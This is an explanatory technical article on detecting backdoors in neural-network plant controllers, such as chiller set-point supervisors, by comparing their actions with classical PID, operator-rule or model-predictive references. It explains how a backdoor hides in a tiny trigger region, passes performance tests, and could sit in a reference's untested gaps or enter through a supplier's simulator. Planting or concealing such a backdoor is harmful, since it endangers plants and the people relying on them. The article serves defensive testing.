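# Testing learned controllers for backdoors by comparing them with classical controllers

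## What the test compares and what it looks for

A controller is a device or program that keeps a physical process, such as a building's cooling system or a chemical reactor, running within the limits its operators set. Engineers call the process the plant. Most plants run on classical controllers, which follow formulas or rules that engineers wrote and can read. Some owners have begun to install learned controllers instead, usually to save energy. A learned controller is typically a neural network that a supplier trained on data or in simulation. Engineers cannot easily tell from its numerical weights how it will behave, and whoever trained it could have planted a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes it act harmfully in a few chosen conditions. One way to search for a backdoor is to give the learned controller and a classical one the same readings and investigate the cases where their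 actions differ widely without a good reason.

### Controllers and the plants they run

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic arrangement. Sensors measure the plant and send the measurements to the controller. The controller uses these and its set-points, which are the values the plant should hold, to work out commands for actuators such as valves, switches and motors. The actuators change the plant, the sensors measure the change, and the loop repeats.

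One example is a chilled-water plant, which cools a large building. A chiller cools water, pumps push the water through coils in the air ducts, and the water returns warmer. *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, divides control of such a plant into levels. Each local loop holds one set-point, for instance by opening a coil valve until the air leaving the coil is cool enough. A supervisory controller above the loops chooses the set-points.

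One of those set-points is the temperature of the water leaving the chiller. If it is too low, ice can form on the chiller's evaporator tubes, and if it is too high, the coils no longer dry the air properly and the rooms become humid. Between those limits, adjusting the set-point can save energy. In the simulated plants of *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), warmer water improved the chiller's efficiency by roughly 3% per kelvin, but it also required more flow, and pump power rises with about the cube of the flow. The best set-point in one plant was about 7.75 °C at low load and 5.6 °C at high load.

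Local loops mostly use PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control. FBSwiki's *PID Control*, the companion page to a control textbook, gives the control signal as the sum of three terms computed from the error, the gap between set-point and measurement. The proportional term grows with the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small persistent offset eventually produces a correction. The derivative term projects the error's current trend a short way ahead. If a valve is already fully open and the error persists, the integral term keeps growing, and the plant has to overshoot the set-point before it shrinks again. A PID loop can therefore take different actions on identical measurements, depending on what it has stored. For this reason, a *plant state* here means everything a controller acts on at one moment: the measurements, the set-points and any stored values.

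Model-predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant. At each step the controller forecasts how the plant would respond to various sequences of actions over the next minutes or hours. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost, where the cost typically penalises both distance from the set-point and actuator effort, and it can rule out sequences that break the plant's limits. It then carries out only the first action, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation.

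An operator rule is simpler. It is a written instruction that an operator or a small program can follow. ASHRAE (2021) published one for the chilled-water set-point in its guideline on control sequences. In the version for coils with their own pumps, the set-point starts at its lowest value and rises by about 0.4 °C every five minutes. When the building sends more than two requests for colder water, the rule also lowers the set-point by about 0.6 °C for each request beyond the second, up to about 1.4 °C at a time. Anyone can work through this on paper and see why the set-point has its current value.

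Reinforcement learning produces a controller without anyone writing its rule. The controller, or *policy*, is a function from plant states to actions. During training it acts on a plant or, more often, on a simulation of one. Each action earns a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the policy to collect more of it. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, a study of vehicle controllers, write the quantity to maximise as the expected value of

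r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor that usually makes distant rewards count for less. In the chiller-plant experiments covered by *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the reward was the negative of the energy the plant used over a five-minute step. The learned controller there recommended set-points, which the existing local loops then tracked, and the plant's written sequence of operations took over again whenever the learned controller had no safe action available. This layout suits a comparison well, since the older rule is still installed and its output is of the same kind.

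### A controller with a backdoor

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoored policy by two conditions. Without the trigger it behaves approximately like a clean policy, and with the trigger it behaves approximately like a target policy that the attacker chose. To put this in terms of a plant, let *s* be a plant state, *b(s)* the backdoored controller's action in that state, and *c(s)* the action of a clean controller trained for the same job. The *trigger region* T is the set of plant states in which the backdoor is active. The *payload* p is the harmful action. Then:

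- outside T, b(s) ≈ c(s)
- inside T, b(s) ≈ p

The second line has an approximate sign because set-points and valve positions vary continuously. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) explains that an attacker in that setting cannot force one exact action and instead minimizes the average distance from it. Yu and colleagues also include triggers that unfold over several time steps. The definition above covers those only if the plant state includes values that record the earlier steps.

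Some numbers will make this concrete. In the example plant the controller picks a supply-water set-point between 5 and 12 °C every five minutes. It has six inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- the cooling load
- the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which reflects humidity as well as heat
- the return-water temperature
- the position of the most open coil valve
- the supply-air set-point
- the time of day

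The classical controller, called the *reference controller*, is an operator rule that lowers the set-point linearly from 11 °C at zero load to 6 °C at full load. The learned controller usually stays within 1.5 °C of this rule. Neither controller stores anything between steps, so the plant state each one acts on consists only of the six inputs.

The learned controller has a backdoor whose trigger region is a box in which three inputs each lie in a band 2% wide: load between 0.79 and 0.81, wet-bulb temperature between 0.60 and 0.62, and supply-air set-point between 0.45 and 0.47. The other three inputs can take any value. At that load the rule gives about 7 °C. The payload is 12 °C, which is too warm to dry the air in a building at four-fifths of its design load. A simple alarm on the output set-point would not help, because 12 °C is reasonable when the load is close to zero.

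Ordinary performance tests are poorly suited to finding such a backdoor. They run the controller for some weeks or months, on the plant or in simulation, and add up energy use and comfort violations. The trigger region fills 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 of the input space, or eight parts in a million. A year contains about 105,000 five-minute steps, so if the plant's states were spread evenly, fewer than one step a year would fall inside the region. Real plant states cluster, so the true count could be zero or dozens, but either way a handful of bad steps would hardly change an annual total. Energy use might briefly improve, since the chiller has less work to do just after its set-point jumps from 7 to 12 °C.

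The attacker also has good reason to make the controller score well. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* counts an attack as stealthy when the poisoned policy performs similarly to an unpoisoned one trained with the same algorithm. Wang and colleagues came close to this with their backdoored vehicle controllers, which lost at most 1% of their cumulative reward in normal operation. A good score therefore does little to distinguish a clean controller from a competently backdoored one.

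### Comparing two controllers that should differ

A tester who had the clean controller c could compute b(s) − c(s) over many plant states and look for large values, but plant owners rarely have c. Yu and colleagues assume a defender who receives only the finished policy and lacks the resources to retrain it, and their method measures departures from statistics gathered in clean runs. *PolicyGuard* (2026) similarly learns what normal behaviour looks like from episodes recorded in a normal environment. A classical controller offers a different basis for comparison, one that need not come from the neural network's supplier and that an engineer can check line by line.

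The procedure has a precedent in software. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. A generator can produce millions of random test programs, but nobody can work out by hand what each one should do. McKeeman's solution was to feed the same test to several comparable compilers. If one gave a different result, the test might have exposed a bug, and someone had to examine it. This uses computer time to save human effort, because very few tests of usable software produce different results.

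McKeeman observed that two compilers can disagree and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices open. Two controllers can likewise disagree without either being wrong. He also observed that most of the bugs found were in the comparison compilers rather than in DIGITAL's own. Similarly, a wide gap between a learned controller and an operator rule may expose an old fault in the rule.

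Other things do not carry over so well. The compilers had a common standard to meet, and McKeeman suggested using the method when a new compiler replaces an old one precisely because the new one has to duplicate the old behaviour. An owner who buys a learned controller is paying for different behaviour. Write *r(s)* for the reference controller's action. The difference that a tester can measure then has two parts:

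b(s) − r(s) = [b(s) − c(s)] + [c(s) − r(s)]

The tester can observe only the sum of the two brackets. The first is the effect of the backdoor, which is close to zero outside the trigger region. The second is the legitimate difference between a clean learned controller and the rule, which can be large in many places.

Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that the learned controller in the example stays within 1.5 °C of the rule in 98% of plant states, and that a tester draws 100,000 states evenly from the input space. About 2,000 of them will show a larger gap for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, while the expected number inside the trigger region is 0.8. A 5 °C gap is somewhat stronger evidence than a 2 °C gap, but it is not conclusive, because a learned controller might have a good reason for a large departure, such as cooling the building early, before electricity becomes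 expensive in the afternoon. A gap is suspicious when it is much larger than the learned controller usually shows in similar conditions and nobody can find a good reason for it.

The tester chooses a reference controller and decides how to measure *divergence*, the difference between that controller's actions and the learned controller's in the same plant state. The tester then chooses which states to try, which matters a great deal when the target is eight millionths of the space. The tester counts a divergence as explained if a reason fixed in advance, such as lower cost within the plant's limits, holds up when checked. Nearby states with large unexplained divergences form a *candidate region*, a possible trigger region that needs investigation. The owner then acts on the result, for instance by handing control back to the operator rule in that region until someone finds the cause.

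## How much learned controllers differ from the ones they replace

The test has to tolerate legitimate differences between a clean learned controller and the reference, but published trials rarely report how large these differences are. Most report energy savings, which are a rough guide at best because a 10% saving could come from moving a set-point by half a degree all year or by five degrees for a few weeks. Trials that also describe what the learned controller did differently are more useful to a tester.

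### Cooling plants under learned control

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who applied them by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions whose effects were too uncertain, then picked the remaining action that was predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety limits. The data centre's local control system then checked that action against its own limits.

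At launch, the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had in the past. Nine months later the figure was about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, though a comparison with past performance cannot rule out other changes at the sites. Operators also noticed that the recommendation system tended to recommend spreading the cooling load over more machines. The later version surprised them by making colder water than normal in winter, which saved energy.

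On a plot of divergence, the winter behaviour might look much like a backdoor, since it departed from normal practice in only one part of the year. It had a good physical reason, but the operators had not thought of it beforehand. The rise from 12% to 30% also suggests that the controller's behaviour kept changing, so a tester who measured its usual departures in the first month could not rely on those measurements in the ninth.

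*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives much more detail about two later trials, which DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One trial was at a chiller plant serving several university buildings, and the other at a plant serving a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller, BCOOLER, read 50 measurements and chose values for 12 actions, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of machines running, but a hand-written rule determined how many chillers to use.

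Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of actions that satisfied the plant's 59 action constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and whether it would break any of 24 further constraints on measurements such as water temperature. BCOOLER discarded the combinations that seemed likely to break one. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed.

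Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the plant's rule-based sequence of operations ran on alternate days, so both ran under similar weather and weekly patterns of demand. The researchers dropped the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based sequence beforehand, so the savings might have been larger at an average plant.

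The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller has fewer choices when the machines run close to full capacity. If that is right, a clean controller should stay closer to the reference at high load. A 5 °C gap at 80% load, like the one in the example plant, would then be more suspicious than the same gap at 30%.

They also identified two things that BCOOLER did differently. One was how it chose the temperature set-point for the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers outside. In the data they examined, the rule-based sequence held this set-point constant, while BCOOLER's often differed from it considerably and was lower on average. The lower set-point made the towers work harder but saved more energy at the chillers.

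The other difference came from a faulty sensor. The supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C). BCOOLER sometimes set a chiller to 47 °F (8.3 °C), which delivered water at 45 °F because the chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe. BCOOLER had learned this offset from data. An engineer who compared only the two controllers' code and outputs would not have found the reason for the apparent violation, because the cause was in the plant's instruments.

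Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based sequence, partly to check that BCOOLER was working properly. Several times the sequence had taken an action that BCOOLER's constraints forbade, so they worked with Trane to relax those constraints. They found real errors on a working plant this way, but they were looking for malfunctions and missed savings, and had no reason to think that anyone had hidden a harmful rule.

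BCOOLER would also be awkward to test. To gather data, it tried promising actions with uncertain results in about 5% of steps. With 288 five-minute steps in a day, that comes to about 14 exploratory actions daily, whereas the example plant might enter its trigger region once a year. A tester would need to switch exploration off or obtain a log that marks the exploratory steps. The team also retrained the networks every day, so a comparison would cover only the controller in use that day.

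A controller with a single output is easier to examine. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes one that sets only the airflow into a data centre. The controller it replaced calculated the airflow from a few inputs, such as server load and the temperature in front of the servers. Meta trained the new controller in a simulator and plotted both controllers' set-points over a week. Across a pilot region, fan energy fell by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and the reduction in airflow varied with the temperature of the supply air.

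Here a tester knows that the legitimate difference is usually that the learned controller supplies less air. This helps the tester detect a payload that supplies far too much air. It helps less with one that gives the servers too little, because that would look like a larger version of the normal saving. The example backdoor poses some of the same difficulty, because warmer water also saves energy at the chiller.

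Stored cooling can produce even larger legitimate gaps. Guo, Coffman and Barooah (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant*, simulated a plant that could fill a cold-water tank when electricity was cheap and draw on the tank when electricity was expensive. The rule-based controller filled the tank at full flow when the price was below its average over the past four hours and emptied it at full flow when the price was above that average, so it sometimes ran out of cold water before the price peaked. The learned controller always had enough left for the peak, and it cut the weekly electricity bill from $2,214 to $2,051, a saving of about 7% (Guo and colleagues report 8%).

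When the price starts to climb, the rule commands full discharge, at 30 kg of water per second. A learned controller that is saving its water for the peak may command none. The two commands then differ by half the tank's flow range. The learned controller is right, but a tester who looked only at that moment could not tell, because the benefit comes hours later.

### Where classical control does as well

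All of these savings are measured against rules or past practice, which may be easy to beat. Guo and colleagues quote savings of 9.7% and 10.8% from other studies that used model-predictive control on similar plants, slightly more than their own learned controller achieved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* generally finds in its simulations that when a computer can solve the control problem exactly, the exact solution matches or beats the learned one.

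*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in an occupied house in Indiana. Each controller adjusted a heat pump's thermostat for about a month, the model-predictive one in early 2023 and the learned one in early 2025. After correcting for outdoor temperature, the researchers found that model-predictive control saved 18.1% and the learned controller 20.9% relative to a constant setting. With 23 usable days for each, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.80).

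Part of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house colder. The indoor temperature averaged 18.3 °C, against 19.1 °C under model-predictive control, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. When the researchers also corrected for indoor temperature, the order reversed, and model-predictive control saved 11.3% against the learned controller's 8.0%. That difference was not significant either.

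Results from simulated vehicles are also mixed. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (Sarhadi, 2025) tested several controllers on steering an underwater vehicle through a 20° turn, with rudder limits, outside disturbances and sensor noise. The learned controller took 5.6 seconds to settle and overshot by about 9%. A model-predictive controller that accounted for the rudder limits took 3.8 seconds and overshot by 3%, and a PID controller with a correction for those limits did better still on both measures. However, the learned controller stayed stable, unlike a plain PID controller that had done very well in an easier test.

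*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) compares ten controllers at following an undersea pipeline, with 30 runs each. The two best learned controllers finished every run, with typical errors of 0.142 m and 0.146 m, compared with 0.215 m for PID. A third learned controller finished 63% of its runs. A fourth had the smallest error of all, 0.055 m, but finished none of its runs because it followed the first straight section almost perfectly and then stopped at the route's only corner.

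Nobody planted that behaviour. A controller can work well almost everywhere and fail in one small region simply because its training went wrong. Comparing the controller with PID would expose the failure at the corner, which the owner would want to know about, but the failure would not be evidence of an attack.

There is less evidence from real plants than the number of papers on learned control might suggest. Mulayim and colleagues counted only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed trials in homes. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms, and that simplified assumptions about load inflate simulation results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) points to a lack of comprehensive tests on standard control problems.

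This weakens a common defence of a large divergence, that the savings depend on it. If a classical controller can save as much, the supplier should have to show that the particular departure adds to the savings. Some owners choose learned control for other reasons, such as quicker installation. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing their learned controller in another house would take about six days of work, against nine for the model-predictive one. An owner who mainly wants to save those three days has little reason to accept large, unexplained departures.

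Controllers with equal savings can still act differently. On one cold day the learned controller in Indiana kept the house one to two degrees below the occupants' preference, while the model-predictive controller stayed closer to it. The learned controller also ended up giving no weight to the heat pump's energy use, and Mulayim and colleagues could not clearly explain why. Controllers without backdoors can therefore behave oddly too, and their designers may be unable to explain the behavior.

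### Four kinds of learned controller

The expected difference between a learned controller and a classical one depends mostly on what the designer uses the neural network for. The network may imitate a classical controller, correct one, choose set-points for one, or replace one.

**Imitators.** A model-predictive controller has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which can be too slow for cheap hardware. A designer can instead train a network to reproduce its actions. The network can then be compared with the controller it copies, and without a backdoor the two should differ only through training error. Chin and colleagues trained a small network to copy their PID controller from 15 recorded runs, and it followed the pipeline with an error of 0.211 m, compared with 0.215 m for the original. The similar errors are encouraging, but the two controllers' actions could still differ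 greatly in a particular state.

A designer can set such a limit and check it by sampling. Suppose the imitator should stay within ε of the original, where ε is an error that the plant can safely tolerate. The tester draws N plant states at random and finds no larger gap. If a fraction q of all states did exceed the limit, the chance of missing every one of them would be

(1 − q)^N

Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/N. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/N of the states break the limit. The trigger region in the example plant covers eight in a million states, and lowering the bound to that level takes about 375,000 samples. A check with 100,000 states would miss the region 45% of the time. The result holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the states, so a check on ordinary operating data is weak evidence about conditions that rarely occur in the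 plant.

If the tester finds a large divergence, energy savings don't justify it, because the network was only supposed to copy the classical controller. Either the network was poorly trained in that region or someone tampered with it, and the supplier has to fix it in both cases. However, a controller that starts by imitating another may not continue to do so. The learned controller in Indiana started by imitating the house's existing control, and Mulayim and colleagues chose the version that copied it most closely, partly for safety. The learned controller then updated itself every day and moved away from the existing control.

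With a learned correction, the classical controller still runs, and the network adds a small adjustment to its output. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) mentions a design of this general type, which combines a proportional-integral controller with reinforcement learning to operate a throttle valve. If the network only adds a term δ(s), the divergence is exactly δ(s), and the tester can read it directly. Designers often cap this term. With a cap of 1 °C, the backdoor in the example plant could raise the set-point from 7 °C to 8 °C but not to 12 °C. A divergence larger than the cap would mean that the cap had failed. A backdoor that stays under the cap is harder to detect but can do less damage.

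In other designs the network adjusts the gains of a PID loop, the numbers that multiply its three terms. When the measurement sits steadily at its set-point, the proportional and derivative terms are zero whatever their gains, so a loop with dangerous gains may give the same output as a safe one until something disturbs the plant. The tester should therefore compare the gains of these controllers as well as their actions.

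BCOOLER, Meta's airflow controller and the learned controller in the example plant are all set-point supervisors. When one of them diverges widely from the classical controller, the cause could be a pre-cooling strategy, a response to a bad sensor, a training fault or a backdoor. The tester therefore has to subtract how much the controller usually diverges in similar conditions and look for a reason for the rest.

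A **full replacement** drives the actuators itself, with no classical loop underneath. Two sound controllers can differ greatly in their individual actions. In the easier of Sarhadi's two tests, the learned controller's largest rudder command was 20° and a model-predictive controller's was 2.25°, yet both brought the vehicle to the right heading. A large divergence in one state is therefore little evidence of a backdoor in a full replacement, and the tester learns more by simulating what each controller does to the plant over the following minutes or hours.

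The test is weakest for the learned controllers that promise the largest savings, because they tend to differ most from their references even without a backdoor. Suppose an imitator in the example plant normally stays within 0.2 °C of its reference. The backdoor's 5 °C gap is 25 times that. The supervisor usually stays within 1.5 °C, so the same gap is only about three times its normal range.

Sometimes an owner can keep a learned controller's improvement without keeping the network. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) trained learned controllers on a simulated industrial process with three inputs. Over 50 training runs, their best algorithm either solved the problem or failed badly. In the successful runs, it held two of the inputs at constant values that nobody had thought to try. Gu and colleagues then fixed those two inputs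 at those values and controlled the third with a retuned PID loop. This scored −203, compared with −205 for the best learned controller and −292 for PID with default settings, where a score closer to zero is better.

The controller that finally ran the process was a PID loop with two fixed numbers, so it could not hide a rule that depends on the plant state. But the researchers tested it on only one target value, and constants are enough only where the best settings don't change. In a chilled-water plant the best set-point changes with the load, so an owner who kept it constant would lose part of the saving.

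## Choosing and preparing the reference controller

Many plants keep their old controller as a fallback, and it could serve as the reference, but it may be the wrong choice. A PID loop, an operator rule and a model-predictive controller use different information, so each exposes some payloads and misses others. Even a good reference can mislead the tester if it runs on incomplete plant states or has the same origin as the learned controller.

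### What each type of reference can expose

PID loops are the easiest reference controllers to find. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. A PID loop reads one measurement and its set-point, and computes its output with only a few multiplications. This makes it a good reference for a learned controller that moves a valve or pump directly. For example, if the air leaving a cooling coil is too warm and the learned controller's command is to close the coil's valve, the PID loop's command is to open it, so the two differ at once.

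A PID loop would not help detect the backdoor in the example plant. The backdoor raises the chilled-water set-point to 12 °C, and the loop underneath would hold the water at 12 °C because it has no information about whether a set-point is sensible.

An operator rule works at this level. The rule in the example plant gives about 7 °C inside the trigger region, which exposes the payload. However, the rule uses only the load. On a very humid day, a payload of 8.5 °C might leave the rooms damp, but it would differ from the rule's output by only 1.5 °C, which is within the learned controller's usual range.

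Model-predictive control uses the most information, including the plant's limits and forecasts of weather and prices. Sarhadi attributes its popularity to its ability to handle several constraints at once. As a reference, it can expose payloads that cause harm later, such as emptying a cold-water tank hours before electricity becomes expensive. Its actions should also match those of a learned controller that saves the water for a good reason, as Guo and colleagues' controller did. All of this depends on an accurate plant model.

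A model predictive controller is slow because it has to solve an optimisation problem for every query. For a nonlinear plant, this problem is often non-convex, according to *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025), so the solver can stop at a plan that is not the best one. If each solution takes two seconds, a sample of 375,000 plant states takes almost nine days on one processor. An operator rule could process the same sample in seconds.

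For plants with a linear model, linear limits and a convex quadratic cost, the best action is a piecewise linear function of the plant state, according to the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A computer can therefore work out the pieces in advance and save time during the test by looking up the right one. *Accounting for Optimal Control in the Sizing of Isolated Hybrid Renewable Energy* (2026) describes this as using more storage to reduce computing time. A neural network trained to imitate the reference controller would also be faster, but it generally loses the controller's guarantees of stability and of staying within limits, and the tester would be comparing one neural network with another.

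| Reference | What it reads | Time per query | Where it is valid | Payloads it exposes best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID loop | One measurement, its set-point and stored values | Negligible | Near the conditions engineers tuned it for | Actuator commands that push a measurement away from its set-point |
| Operator rule | A few measurements | Negligible | Conditions its writers had in mind | Set-points far from normal practice |
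| Model-predictive controller | Many measurements, limits and forecasts | Often seconds | Where its plant model is accurate | Actions that break a limit or raise costs later |

A tester who has both an operator rule and a model-predictive controller can run the rule on every state and save the slower model-predictive controller for states where the rule differs widely from the learned controller. In the example plant, these are about 2,000 of 100,000 states, which take a little over an hour of computing. This method would skip states where a payload happened to agree with the rule, so the tester should also run the model-predictive controller on a random sample of the other states.

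### Matching the inputs and outputs

Both controllers have to receive the same plant state, each in the units it expects. The learned controller in the example plant takes inputs scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a load input of 1 means the highest load in the supplier's training data, which was 90% of the building's design load. An input of 0.80 then means 72% of design load, for which the rule gives 7.4 °C. A tester who put 0.80 straight into the rule would get 7.0 °C. This 0.4 °C error is small enough to go unnoticed, but similar errors would affect the whole test.

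The outputs of the learned controller and the reference have to be at the same level of control. If the learned controller produces valve positions and the reference produces set-points, the tester can pass the reference's set-point through the plant's own PID loop and compare the two valve positions. Converting a valve position back to a set-point is harder, because many set-points can lead to the same valve position, especially when the valve is fully open.

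### Restoring the controller's memory

Plant logs usually contain measurements and set-points but often leave out the values the controller stored. The PID program in Åström and Murray's textbook keeps three numbers from one step to the next: the integral term, a smoothed derivative term and the last measurement. In practice the integral term matters most. In a survey they cite of controllers in more than 100 boiler-turbine units, 94.4% of the controllers had no derivative term, only proportional and integral ones.

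A small example shows what happens when the integral term is wrong. Suppose that a learned controller has replaced the loop that opens a coil valve to keep the air at 13 °C. The old loop, which now serves as the reference, works in one-minute steps. If *e* is the number of degrees by which the air is too warm and *I* is the integral term, then:

- valve opening (%) = 10e + I
- next I = I + 2e

At one step the air is at 13.4 °C and I is 54.2, so the loop opens the valve to 4 + 54.2 = 58.2%. I then rises by 0.8 to 55.0. A minute later the air is at 13.5 °C, and the loop outputs 5 + 55 = 60%. The learned controller outputs 62% in the same state, so the divergence is 2 percentage points.

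Suppose the tester takes the second measurement from the log and starts the old loop with I at zero. The loop calls for 5%, and the divergence appears to be 57 points. This divergence comes entirely from the missing integral term, but the tester could mistake it for a serious fault in the learned controller.

The tester can recover the term by working backwards from the log, which shows that the valve was 58.2% open when the air was at 13.4 °C. Subtracting the proportional part, 4, gives 54.2, and adding 0.8 gives 55.0. Industrial controllers do something similar when an operator switches a loop from manual to automatic. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a program that calculates the integral term needed to match the output the operator had set. MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer Between Manual and PID Control* simulates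 the switch with and without this kind of adjustment, which it calls tracking mode. Tracking mode keeps the plant running smoothly through the switch, which otherwise causes a large transient.

Tracking mode can spoil the comparison. While the learned controller drives the valve, a PID loop in tracking mode keeps adjusting its integral term so that its output matches the learned controller's. The two logged outputs will therefore be almost identical, whatever the learned controller does. The tester should instead take the integral term from the previous step and calculate the output the loop would have produced next.

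Resetting the reference controller too often can hide a slow payload. If a payload closes the valve by 3 points a minute and the tester resets the reference to the valve's actual position every minute, the gap is only about 4 points at first, although the valve moves 45 points in 15 minutes. Never resetting the reference causes the opposite problem, because a harmless difference can then produce a large gap. If the learned controller keeps the air 0.5 °C above the set-point, the reference's integral term grows by 1 point a minute, and after 40 minutes the reference's output reaches fully open. Resetting every 15 minutes is a reasonable compromise here, since the harmless offset then adds at most 15 points to the gap, while the payload produces a gap of at least 45.

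Operator rules can have memory too. The ASHRAE rule, for example, adjusts the set-point from its current value. If a backdoor raises the set-point from 7 to 12 °C and holds it there, the learned controller and the rule differ by about 5 °C at the first step. After that, the rule starts from 12 °C and lowers the set-point by at most 1.4 °C at a time, so the gap shrinks to 1.4 °C or less. The tester should therefore run the rule from its own earlier set-point for a while, as with the PID loop.

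A model-predictive controller often stores estimates of quantities that no sensor measures, such as the heat held in a building's walls. Åström and Murray warn that these estimates go wrong if the controller updates them with the action it commanded when the actuator delivered a different one. The tester should therefore update the estimates with the actions the plant received, even though the learned controller chose them.

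The tester can check all this preparation with a replay, feeding the reference logged plant states from days when the old controller ran the plant. If the reference does not reproduce the logged actions, the tester has probably made a mistake in the inputs, the units or the memory.

### Limits, delays and equally good plans

A PID loop may calculate a valve opening of 130% when the learned controller commands 100%. Both would open the valve fully, so the tester should limit both commands to the actuator's range before comparing them. The reference also needs whatever protection against windup the installed loop has. Åström and Murray simulate a car's cruise control on a hill so steep that the throttle reaches its limit. Without protection, the integral term keeps growing for 20 seconds, and the car then overshoots its set speed, taking another 15 seconds to settle. A reference without this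 protection would produce false divergences each time after the actuator reached its limit.

Limits on an actuator's speed need separate treatment from limits on its range, since Sarhadi notes that the two affect a control loop differently. Suppose the example plant lets the set-point change by at most 1 °C per step. When the load jumps from 40% to 80%, the rule's set-point goes from 9 to 7 °C, but the plant would first receive 8 °C. Comparing that 8 °C with a learned controller's command of 7 °C, before the limit is applied to it, would give a false gap of 1 °C.

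Applying the limit to both commands removes the false gap, but it also makes the payload look smaller, since a jump from 7 to 12 °C becomes a jump from 7 to 8 °C at the first step. The tester should also compare the commands before the limit is applied, when the full 5 °C gap is visible immediately.

Delays cause similar errors. If the rule uses a load reading five minutes older than the learned controller's, and the load is rising by 10% of its design value per step, the two set-points will differ by an extra 0.5 °C. The tester has to line up the readings by the time each controller received them.

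A model-predictive controller may also have several equally good plans. With two identical chillers, running only chiller A costs the same as running only chiller B. If the reference runs A and the learned controller runs B, their commands to both machines differ completely, but the plant behaves almost the same. Comparing the number of running chillers solves the problem in this case.

For other cases, the tester can make the learned controller's action the first step of a plan and let the solver choose the rest. Suppose the best plan for the next hour uses 400 kWh, and the best plan that starts with the learned controller's action uses 401 kWh. The two controllers' actions are then almost equally good, even if they look very different. If the second plan used 460 kWh, or if the solver found no plan within the plant's limits, that would point to a real difference. This check requires solving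 a second problem for each state. For non-convex problems, the tester should also start the solver from several initial guesses, since each may lead to a different plan.

### Where the reference is unreliable

Sarhadi points out that engineers design controllers for particular kinds and ranges of uncertainty. Outside those ranges, the reference may be the one that is wrong. Before looking at any divergences, the tester should list the conditions in which the reference is unreliable. A list written afterwards would make it too easy to dismiss an awkward result. Typical entries are:

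- start-up, shutdown and manual operation
- loads or weather that the rule's writers did not consider
- sensor readings that fail a basic plausibility check
- states in which the optimisation finds no plan within the limits, or runs out of time
- conditions in which the plant model's forecasts do not match the logged measurements

These exclusions can add up to a large part of the input space. Suppose engineers wrote the example rule for loads above 10% and never checked it in the top tenth of the wet-bulb range. If the tester excludes both the low loads and the high wet-bulb temperatures, 19% of the input space goes untested. An attacker who knew about these gaps would have good reason to put the trigger region in one of them.

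The tester should therefore record the excluded states as untested and look for another way to check them. A model-predictive controller might work at low load if its model fits data from low-load days. Sometimes a simple limit is enough, such as a maximum water temperature in humid weather. When the optimisation finds no acceptable plan, the tester should also check how the plant got into that state, since the learned controller's earlier actions may have caused it.

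### A reference with a separate origin

The supplier of a learned controller may also offer a simulator. If a model-predictive reference uses that simulator as its plant model, an attacker who plants a backdoor through the simulator could corrupt the reference as well. For example, the simulator might wrongly show 12 °C water drying the air well enough inside the trigger region. A learned controller trained on it would choose 12 °C there to save energy. A model-predictive controller using the same simulator would make the same choice, so the divergence between them would be zero in the trigger region.

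The owner can avoid this by fitting the plant model to the plant's meter readings from before the learned controller arrived, or to data from the chiller's manufacturer. The supplier's staff should not do the fitting. No one should train a reference on the suspect controller's actions, since the reference could learn the payload. A published operator rule is safer than either approach because it comes from an outside source and engineers can read it.

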